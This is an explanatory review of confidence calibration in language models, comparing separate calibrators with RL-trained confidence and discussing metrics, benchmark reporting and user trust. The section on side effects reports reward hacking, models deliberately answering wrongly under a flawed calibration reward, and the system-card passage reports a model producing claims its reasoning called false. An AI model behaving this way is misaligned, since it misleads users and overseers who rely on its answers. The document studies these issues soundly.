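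None of the three changes to the reinforcement learning setup gave a clear improvement, and the direction of each effect varied between seeds. On TriviaQA, all four variants had lower average scores than rescaled P(True), which doesn't require training the model. On NQ-Open, the variant with groups of eight and all thresholds did slightly better than rescaled P(True), but its score was still below zero. The retrained models also hardly responded to the stated threshold. For the two variants trained at all thresholds, raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by only about two percentage points, whereas the calibrator's coverage fell by half.

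The way training compares replies within a group may be part of the problem. If every reply in a group is an answer, right answers score $1-t$ and wrong ones score $-t$. The difference is 1 for any threshold $t$, so the threshold doesn't affect what the model learns from that group. The model can learn when to withhold an answer only from groups that contain both answers and "IDK".

### The human audit and the experiment's limits

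Exact matching marked many correct answers wrong. Terven and colleagues had 150 responses checked, with ChatGPT proposing a label for each and one person reviewing it. Of the 62 answers that exact matching had marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 were wrong and three were unclear. All 64 that it had marked right were right. The sample was not random, so these figures don't give the error rate of exact matching on the whole test, but they suggest that the table's error rates for released answers are too high.

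Correcting the reviewed answers left the calibrator's advantage on TriviaQA at 0.018. On NQ-Open, it raised the calibrator's score from −0.012 to −0.004, close enough to zero that the true value could be positive or negative. The researchers did not change the other grades, and they note that flawed grades may have affected training as well as testing.

The experiment covers one model family and short factual questions in English. Three seeds are few for a method whose results vary so much between runs. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, whereas the calibrator learned from 2,000, so the training budgets were unequal. Reinforcement learning with a penalty helped in an earlier experiment by the same group, where Qwen3-14B scored 0.167 higher on TriviaQA than it did after training for correctness alone. It is still unclear whether this kind of training can do better than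 a filter that needs little compute.

### The case for training the answering model

Training the answering model could leave the developer with only one model to run, let that model consider its uncertainty while it reasons, and improve its answers. The strongest evidence comes from training runs larger than those of Terven and colleagues.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason, answer, analyse their uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives the reward

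$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual reward for correctness minus the squared error that the Brier score averages. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p-p(1-p)$, or $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly.

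If a system releases an answer whenever $q$ is above the threshold, averaging the penalised score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the reward $R$. For example, a right answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets 0.96 by both calculations, and a wrong one gets −0.64. RLCR therefore trains the model for every threshold at once, so the developer can choose one later. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this link between the reward and the release rule in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

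Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with relevant paragraphs removed, and separately on 15,000 maths problems. They compared RLCR with a model trained only for correctness, whose confidence was either stated by the model itself or estimated by a separate calibrator. The calibrator was another full copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the model's graded solutions. The last three columns give averages over datasets not used in training.

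| Training data | System | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | Correctness reward, separate calibrator | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Correctness reward, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
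| | Correctness reward, separate calibrator | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| | RLCR after training on example analyses | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

On questions like those used in training, RLCR was slightly better than the calibrator on HotpotQA, while on maths the calibrator ranked answers better than plain RLCR. On new datasets, RLCR discriminated better in both cases. Damani and colleagues suggest that this advantage could come from reasoning about uncertainty, from sharing internal representations with the answering process, or from having to keep adjusting confidence as the model improves. But both systems had an ECE of 0.21 or more on the new datasets, which is too high for setting a threshold, so both would need rescaling on new kinds of questions.

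The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When the model trained on HotpotQA skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even when prompted to write the same analysis.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to withhold answers when uncertain instead of stating a numerical confidence. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an admission of uncertainty 0. These rewards are twice the penalised score at a threshold of 0.5. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. Right answers rose from 49% of questions to 57%, and wrong ones fell from 44% to 19%. A version that gave no credit for withholding got more questions right, 60%, but also got 40% wrong.

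The improvement in right answers depended on the documents. Without them, the average share of right answers over four datasets fell slightly for Llama, from 32% to 31%, and more for Qwen2.5-7B, from 23% to 19%, although wrong answers fell sharply for both. The main comparison in *TruthRL* includes other training methods but not a separate calibrator, so it is unclear whether a calibrator could have removed as many errors from the version with 60% right answers.

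### Side effects on the answers

A calibrator that only filters answers leaves their content unchanged. Training the model to state its confidence can make its answers worse, especially if the reward is badly designed. If the reward were only the negative squared error of the stated confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

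Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always prevent this. If the squared error counts double, an honest answer has an expected reward of $p-2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. On such questions the model does better by being wrong on purpose. In a HotpotQA test with missing paragraphs, accuracy on the hardest questions was 10% with this reward, compared with 21% when training for correctness alone. On one set of maths problems, the model stopped giving right answers. With the RLCR reward, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the correctness-only model on all the datasets.

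A sound reward can still make training harder. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model is overconfident, a training step that improves accuracy can increase calibration error. If the model's more confident replies are also more often right, making right replies more likely raises its average confidence, which must fall for the model to become calibrated. This doesn't contradict the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best final result, not the steps towards it.

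One solution is to separate the tasks of answering and stating confidence within one model. The reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration affects only the tokens that state the confidence. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way was as accurate as with ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.3% more accurate than with RLCR. Its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

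RLCR had its best calibration on maths when the model was first trained on 500 example analyses, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only for correctness. Damani and colleagues suspect that training on the examples erased some of the model's earlier knowledge.

When a retrained model writes "I don't know", the system also has no candidate answer. With a calibrator, the system still has the answer it withheld, and can pass it to a human expert or release it to a user who accepts more risk.

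### Cost, access and updates

Training a calibrator is usually faster than retraining the model with reinforcement learning. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, each reinforcement learning run took about two hours and each calibrator took about 40 minutes, not counting the time to generate its training answers. A calibrator can learn from a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate new ones throughout training.

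It is less clear which approach is more efficient to run. A calibrator delays the release of each answer because it has to process the answer after the model has finished. A calibrator that is a full second model also takes up more memory, but an adapter on the answering model adds little. RLCR avoids this extra step but makes the model write more, with an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question compared with 92 for the correctness-only model. Skipping the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens but resulted in the higher ECE.

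Retraining also requires access to the answering model's weights, or a provider that offers this kind of training. A text-only calibrator needs neither.

A calibrator makes the threshold easier to change, since the developer only has to compare the same confidence with a different number. RLCR also allows this because the model states its confidence. TruthRL builds the threshold into the model, so each change requires a new training run. Wei and colleagues moved it to 0.25 and 0.75 by changing the reward for withholding an answer. Coverage on CRAG was 85% with the 0.25 threshold and 66% with the 0.75 threshold. At 0.75, 24% of the released answers were wrong, just under the 25% at which answering earns no more reward than withholding.

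When the answering model changes, a developer with a separate calibrator can test the calibrator on the new answers and may only have to rescale it. A developer who retrained the model instead has to repeat the reinforcement learning for each new version. Further training for correctness can also increase overconfidence. In one run by Ma and colleagues, such training raised the average probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to its replies to competition maths problems from 0.88 to above 0.98.

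Reinforcement learning has an advantage while the model is still in development, because the graded answers always come from its current version, whereas a fixed set of labels can become outdated. Wei and colleagues tried labeling questions that the original model got wrong in all 256 attempts, and rewarding the model for withholding answers to them. This didn't improve the results. They attribute this to the model's knowledge changing during training while the labels stayed the same.

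## Judging a system with poor answers and good confidence

A calibrator can be accurate about a model that is usually wrong. If the model gets 30% of questions right and the calibrator identifies most of those correct answers, the combined system gives poor answers but good confidence estimates. Whether it is a good system depends on what people use it for, and no single measure is enough to judge that.

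Answers and confidence need separate scores because a developer can change either without changing the other. Accuracy does not measure confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, its users can find those errors, while the other model is just as confident in its errors as in its right answers, so its users can't tell them apart.

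A system can score well on confidence measures even when most of its answers are wrong. A system that is right 10% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.1 has a calibration error of zero. A system that gets only one answer in a hundred right has a perfect AUROC if it gives that answer the highest confidence.

The Brier score, where lower is better, can favour the system with worse answers. A system that always gives a confidence equal to its accuracy scores 0.09 if it is 10% accurate and 0.24 if it is 60% accurate. The 10% system scores better only because its failures are easier to predict. *EpiCaR* (2026) gives the usual reading of the score: "A lower Brier Score indicates a better-calibrated and more accurate model." This is wrong if "accurate" refers to the answers, since a system that is always wrong and always gives a confidence of 0 has a perfect score.

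### Two systems on the same 1,000 questions

Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions. System A gets 300 right. Its calibrator gives 300 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 270 of those are right. It gives the other 700 a confidence of about 0.04, and 30 of those are right. System B gets 700 right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. The table also shows B after rescaling, which lowers its confidence to 0.7 for every answer.

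| Measure | A | B | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.056 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Penalised score, threshold 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Penalised score, threshold 0.8 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Penalised score, average over all thresholds | 0.122 | 0.225 | 0.245 |
| Average released error rate over all levels of coverage | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

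The penalised scores are easy to check with a formula from Terven and colleagues. At a threshold $t$, the score equals

$$\text{coverage}\times(1-\text{released error rate}-t)$$

At a threshold of 0.5, A releases 300 answers with an error rate of 10%, so it scores 0.3 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.5), or 0.12. B releases every answer, with an error rate of 30%, and scores 0.20. At 0.8, A scores 0.03 and B scores −0.10, because B still releases every answer and only 70% are right.

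For thresholds between about 0.04 and 0.9, A scores $0.27-0.3t$ and B scores $0.7-t$. The scores are equal at $t=0.43/0.7$, or about 0.61, where the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.6 times the reward for a right one. B is the better system when the penalty is smaller than that relative to the reward, and A is better when it is larger.

Rescaling B leaves the crossing point unchanged but stops B from losing points, because above a threshold of 0.7 the rescaled system withholds every answer and scores zero. A's lead at 0.8 then shrinks from 0.13 to 0.03. Above 0.9, A also withholds every answer and the systems tie. A is therefore better than the rescaled B only when the penalty for a wrong answer is between 1.6 and nine times the reward for a right one.

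That range covers a lot of ordinary work in which unanswered questions can be passed to someone else. A customer-service desk could let A reply to 300 enquiries, 30 of them wrongly, and have its staff handle the other 700. With B, the desk would have to send out 300 wrong replies or have its staff handle all 1,000 enquiries. B is better for a programmer whose tests will catch a wrong suggestion, or for someone who wants ideas and would check each one anyway. B is also better when nobody else can answer the questions and a doubtful answer is better than none.

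Someone who can still improve both systems should compare the highest score each could reach with its current answers. A perfect calibrator would release all the right answers and no others, for a score of $(1-t)$ times the accuracy. At a threshold of 0.8, that limit is 0.06 for A and 0.14 for B. A already scores half its limit, while the rescaled B scores zero. To match A, a calibrator for B would have to release 300 answers of which 270 are right, and it would have 700 right answers to choose from. This would probably be easier than teaching A's model the answers to several hundred more questions, but B's mistakes may be harder to detect than A's.

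B does better on the last two rows of the table, although A does better on ECE, AUROC and the Brier score. The average released error rate is a common summary called AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes it as the average error when answers are kept in order of confidence. The average includes levels of coverage at which nobody would run A, because A would have to release hundreds of answers that its calibrator rates as probably wrong.

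Averaging the penalised score over all thresholds has a similar effect. This average equals half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score, by its link to the RLCR reward, so for the rescaled B it is (0.70 − 0.21)/2. It gives as much weight to uses where mistakes hardly matter as to uses where they do serious harm. A company could find a respectable summary measure on which its preferred system, A or B, scores higher, so a comparison should start from the threshold of the intended use.

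### Comparing confidence across systems of different accuracy

A's Brier score of 0.056 is better than the rescaled B's 0.21. The comparison is fair here because a constant guess would score 0.21 for both systems (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.3). Usually the constant guesses score differently, and then part of any gap in the Brier score comes from the accuracy of the answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, analyse what happens when models of different accuracy show the same confidence. If a model with accuracy $a$ gives every answer a confidence of $q$, then

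$$\mathrm{ECE}=|a-q|,\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=q^2+a(1-2q)$$

If two models give every answer a confidence of $q=0.9$, the one that is right half the time has an ECE of 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.41, while the one that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17. The second looks far better calibrated, even though neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Here the bias favours the more accurate system, but with a calibrated constant guess it favoured a system with 10% accuracy over one with 60%. The direction of the bias depends on how confident the systems are.

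Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and models with and without step-by-step reasoning, on five sets of questions. Larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE (a correlation of −0.67, since a lower ECE is better). They then repeated the comparisons in three ways that control for accuracy:

- using only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong
- reweighting the stronger model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matched the weaker model's
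- having both models judge the same pool of candidate answers

In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of these methods reversed the ranking given by ordinary ECE. That figure is somewhat inflated, because a reversal on any of three tests counted and some reversals involved small gaps. It still casts doubt on claims, based only on a lower ECE, that large or reasoning models are better calibrated.

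Yang and colleagues recommend the reweighting method as the default, but it can penalise a model for being correctly confident. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.8, and another is right 50% of the time and always gives 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated. After reweighting, the first model's answers count as 50% right while its confidence stays at 0.8, so its ECE rises to 0.3, while the less accurate model's ECE stays at 0. The first method has the same weakness, since it also selects answers by whether they are right. Both methods measure confidence on a fixed mixture of right and wrong answers. A user who wants to know whether answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time needs the ordinary calibration error.

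The questions both models got wrong are still worth examining separately. If the stronger model is more confident than the weaker one on them, its good overall ECE partly hides its greater overconfidence there.

A developer can avoid most of the trouble with two simpler habits. To compare calibrators, the developer should give them the same answers to judge, as Terven and colleagues did. To compare whole systems, the developer should give them the same questions and can report how much each system's Brier score improves on the score of its own constant guess. A's score is 73% below that of its constant guess, the rescaled B's is equal to it, and the original B's is 19% above it.

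### Whose confidence it is

A's good confidence is a property of the answering model and the calibrator together, so it does not show that the answering model can distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. The calibrator could have learned from past grades that the model is good at capital cities and bad at dates, while the model itself may answer both kinds of question in the same assured tone.

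The calibrator that Hayes and colleagues trained ranked the answers of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and five other models much better than those models' stated confidence did. It would be wrong to cite the calibrator's AUROC as a fact about Claude or GPT. A company that makes claims about both its model's stated confidence and a calibrator's confidence needs separate evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
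|---|---|
| Answers the system releases at 0.9 are right about 90% of the time | Graded answers from the combined system |
| The model's internal states contain information about its own correctness that the text does not | A probe on those states that does better than a text-only calibrator trained on the same labels |
| The model can state its confidence accurately | The model's own statements, scored without the calibrator |
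| The model states its beliefs honestly | Tests that compare what it asserts under pressure with what it asserts otherwise |

Evidence for one row often doesn't support the next. The probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* were better calibrated than the models' statements, so a model can contain useful information that its statements don't reflect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a test of stated confidence mixes two questions, whether the model represents its uncertainty internally and whether it states that uncertainty accurately.

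Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 tests honesty separately. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Using the 904 MASK prompts, Anthropic first established what Mythos 5.1 believed, then measured how often it avoided contradicting that belief under pressure from a user or from its instructions. Its honesty rate was lower than that of other recent Claude models. When its instructions called for conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, the model wrote in its reasoning that the claims were false but produced them anyway, partly because it judged that the request would do little harm.

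A calibrator would probably give the claim about the moon landing a confidence near zero. The system's confidence would then be very accurate, even though the answer contradicts what the model has learned. Conversely, a model that has learned a misconception can give an answer that matches what it learned, but with too much confidence.

There is a serious argument that it makes no difference to users whether a confidence estimate came from the answering model, a second model or a table of past results. They see only the combined system, and to decide whether to act on an answer, they need to know how often answers with that confidence are right. On this view, a system should not be faulted because its answering model lacks self-knowledge.

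The argument is right about the decision to release an answer. Anthropic takes a similar approach in one part of its safety testing. It releases its models with classifiers that can block a reply or pass the conversation to a less capable model, and it kept them on during its behavioural audit to measure the full system. Passing conversations to other models made some results slightly worse, which an audit of the main model alone would not have shown.

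But other developers may use the same answering model without the calibrator, and the combined system's good record then doesn't apply. In a task with many steps, the model also acts on its own intermediate conclusions before any calibrator assesses the final answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that an overconfident early mistake carries through to later steps, and that checking only the final answer misses it. Finally, the user reads the model's words as well as the calibrator's number. If the answer is "It was definitely 1869" and the number beside it is 35%, the two conflict, and only the number was calibrated. The developer can withhold the answer or have the model reword it, as Mielke and colleagues did.

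### How current benchmarks score confidence

Developers of leading models publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a measure of calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included one, but later releases did not. The review was illustrative and may have missed isolated cases.

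Some developers do report scores that penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall on 41 topics without web access. Declining to answer scores zero, and the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That is twice the penalised score at a threshold of 0.5, so A would get 0.24 and B would get 0.40. Mythos 5.1 got 0.57, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, but the difference is within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 answered more questions than Mythos 5, so it got more right and more wrong.

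A model could get a net score of 0.57 by getting 57% of the questions right and declining the rest, or by answering every question and getting 78.5% right. At a threshold of 0.8, the first model would have a penalised score of 0.11 and the second would have −0.02. Anthropic also publishes the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, so readers can calculate the score at any other threshold. However, the model might decline different questions if told about a heavier penalty, and readers can't tell from a single set of replies whether it would.

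AA-Omniscience also has a non-hallucination rate, which measures how often a model declined to answer, among the questions it did not get right. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy and on the overall index but 15th on this rate. However, the rate is hard to compare between models with different amounts of knowledge.

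A model can decline a low share of the questions it doesn't get right because it guesses too readily, but also because it gets most questions right and has few left to decline. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and each get 20 wrong. The first gets 70 right and declines 10, while the second gets 30 right and declines 50. The first therefore declines 10 of the 30 questions it doesn't get right (33%), and the second declines 50 of 70 (71%). Yet 22% of the answers the first model gives are wrong, compared with 40% for the second.

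The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five grading criteria included transparency (whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations) and consistency (whether it gives materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways).

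These criteria capture failures that a test with one fixed answer per question would miss. Many replies were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such a reply can be right for a user in England and wrong for one in Scotland, so the right confidence depends on who is asking. A calibrator that receives only the question and answer doesn't have this information, so at best it can give the average over all users.

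None of the five criteria compares how confident a chatbot sounds with how often it is right, and 22 questions would be too few to measure that well. Consistency is an imperfect substitute, since a chatbot can give the same outdated figure every day.

### Whether people use the confidence they see

A system that shows every answer with a probability beside it relies on users to understand probabilities, while one that withholds doubtful answers does not. Suppose system A displays all 1,000 answers, and users accept every answer at 0.9 but also a fifth of those at 0.04. They then accept 440 answers, of which 164 are wrong, an error rate of 37% instead of 10%. The penalised score at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.12 to 0.06, even though the calibrator is exactly as good as before.

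This kind of carelessness seems likely. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, research by the Open Data Institute highlighted people's tendency to follow incorrect advice from automated systems. It attributed this to people overlooking signs of error or regarding the system's judgement as better than their own. A small percentage beside an answer is easy to overlook, and the danger is greatest in a system like A, where most answers are wrong.

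Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which users adjusted their trust to how confident a model appeared. Users were likely to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right answers that sounded hesitant. Relying on tone is sensible if it matches the model's accuracy, but harmful if it doesn't. The user study in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* also found that confidence estimates affected how people used a model's answers.

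Much of this evidence is about the tone of an answer, so it doesn't show how well people use an explicit figure such as 70%. They might treat it as near certainty, or ignore it after seeing one confident answer fail. The Alignment Forum entry adds that calibrated confidence helps other people if they know it is calibrated, a condition developers tend to forget. New users have no record to go on, but a developer could show them how often past answers at that confidence level were right, for example "about 9 in 10 answers like this one were correct".

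A convincing test has to measure what people do with the answers. A developer could randomly assign users to see answers with or without confidence scores, then compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. A third group should see only answers whose confidence is above a threshold. If that group does better than the group that sees the scores, withholding low-confidence answers is the safer design, regardless of the calibration error.

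### What a report should contain

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw comparable to omitting basic training settings. Most tests with short answers already grade each answer, so researchers would only need to record a confidence for each one. Machine translation researchers have long been able to estimate a translation's quality without a reference translation, but they rarely report these estimates alongside the system's main score. Long answers are harder because researchers haven't agreed on what makes a whole essay correct. Those who report calibration on long answers should state whether they graded sentences, separate claims or complete replies.

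A calibration score alone would not distinguish A from the rescaled B, which both have an ECE of zero. A useful report on a system with a calibrator would contain:

- the accuracy of all answers before the system withholds any
- the calibration error with error bars, and the number of answers at each level of confidence
- the AUROC and the Brier score
- a curve of released error rate against coverage
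- the penalised score at the thresholds that matter for the intended use
- results for a constant guess equal to the accuracy and for a calibrator that sees only the question
- how the developer obtained the confidence, including the exact prompt

Calibration results need error bars because differences in calibration are often smaller than the noise. If 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the true accuracy is 90%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so anything from 84% to 96% would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 answers at that confidence level, and a test of 1,000 questions may have far fewer.

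Repeated or related answers make the true standard error larger than the usual formula gives. If 1,000 answers come from 100 questions and the ten answers to each question are always all right or all wrong, the standard error is 0.03 instead of 0.009. The remedy is a bootstrap that recomputes the measure on many random resamples of the data, drawing whole groups of related answers each time. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automatic marking, kept each student's answers together when resampling for this reason. For a test like Full Fact's, each group would be all the replies to one question. Daily replies over ten weeks add up to about 1,500 per chatbot, but they cover only 22 questions and so give little evidence of how the chatbot would do on a new one.

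When comparing two systems, the developer should use the same resampled questions for both, so that a sample with many hard questions affects them equally. Terven and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each comparison and also resampled the training runs. Because they planned five comparisons, they used 99% intervals instead of 95% ones, which kept the chance of any false finding across the five to about 5%.

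The report should include AUROC, which measures how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Rescaling can correct the level of the scores but not their ranking, so the ranking matters more to someone choosing a system to build on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than measures of calibration, because it doesn't show whether answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

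Plotting the error rate of released answers against coverage shows detail that AUROC reduces to one number. A's error rate is 10% up to 30% coverage, then climbs to 44% at 50% coverage and 70% when it releases every answer. B's stays at 30%. The curves cross at 39% coverage, so anyone who needs a larger share of the questions answered will get fewer errors from B.

If a calibrator beats the constant-guess baseline but not the question-only baseline, it has learned which questions are hard but can't judge the answers.

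The same answers can get different confidence values depending on how the developer prompts the model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measures this by reading the token probabilities of identical answers in three prompt contexts and comparing each set with the model's stated confidence. It counts how often changing only the context changes which of the two signals is better. Readers cannot repeat the comparison if a report describes its method as "token probabilities" without giving the prompt.

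Developers can help readers by also publishing the number of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence. For A, these are 270 right and 30 wrong at 0.9, and 30 right and 670 wrong at 0.04. With these four counts, readers can recalculate every result for A in the table of the two systems and find its score at a threshold the developer didn't consider.
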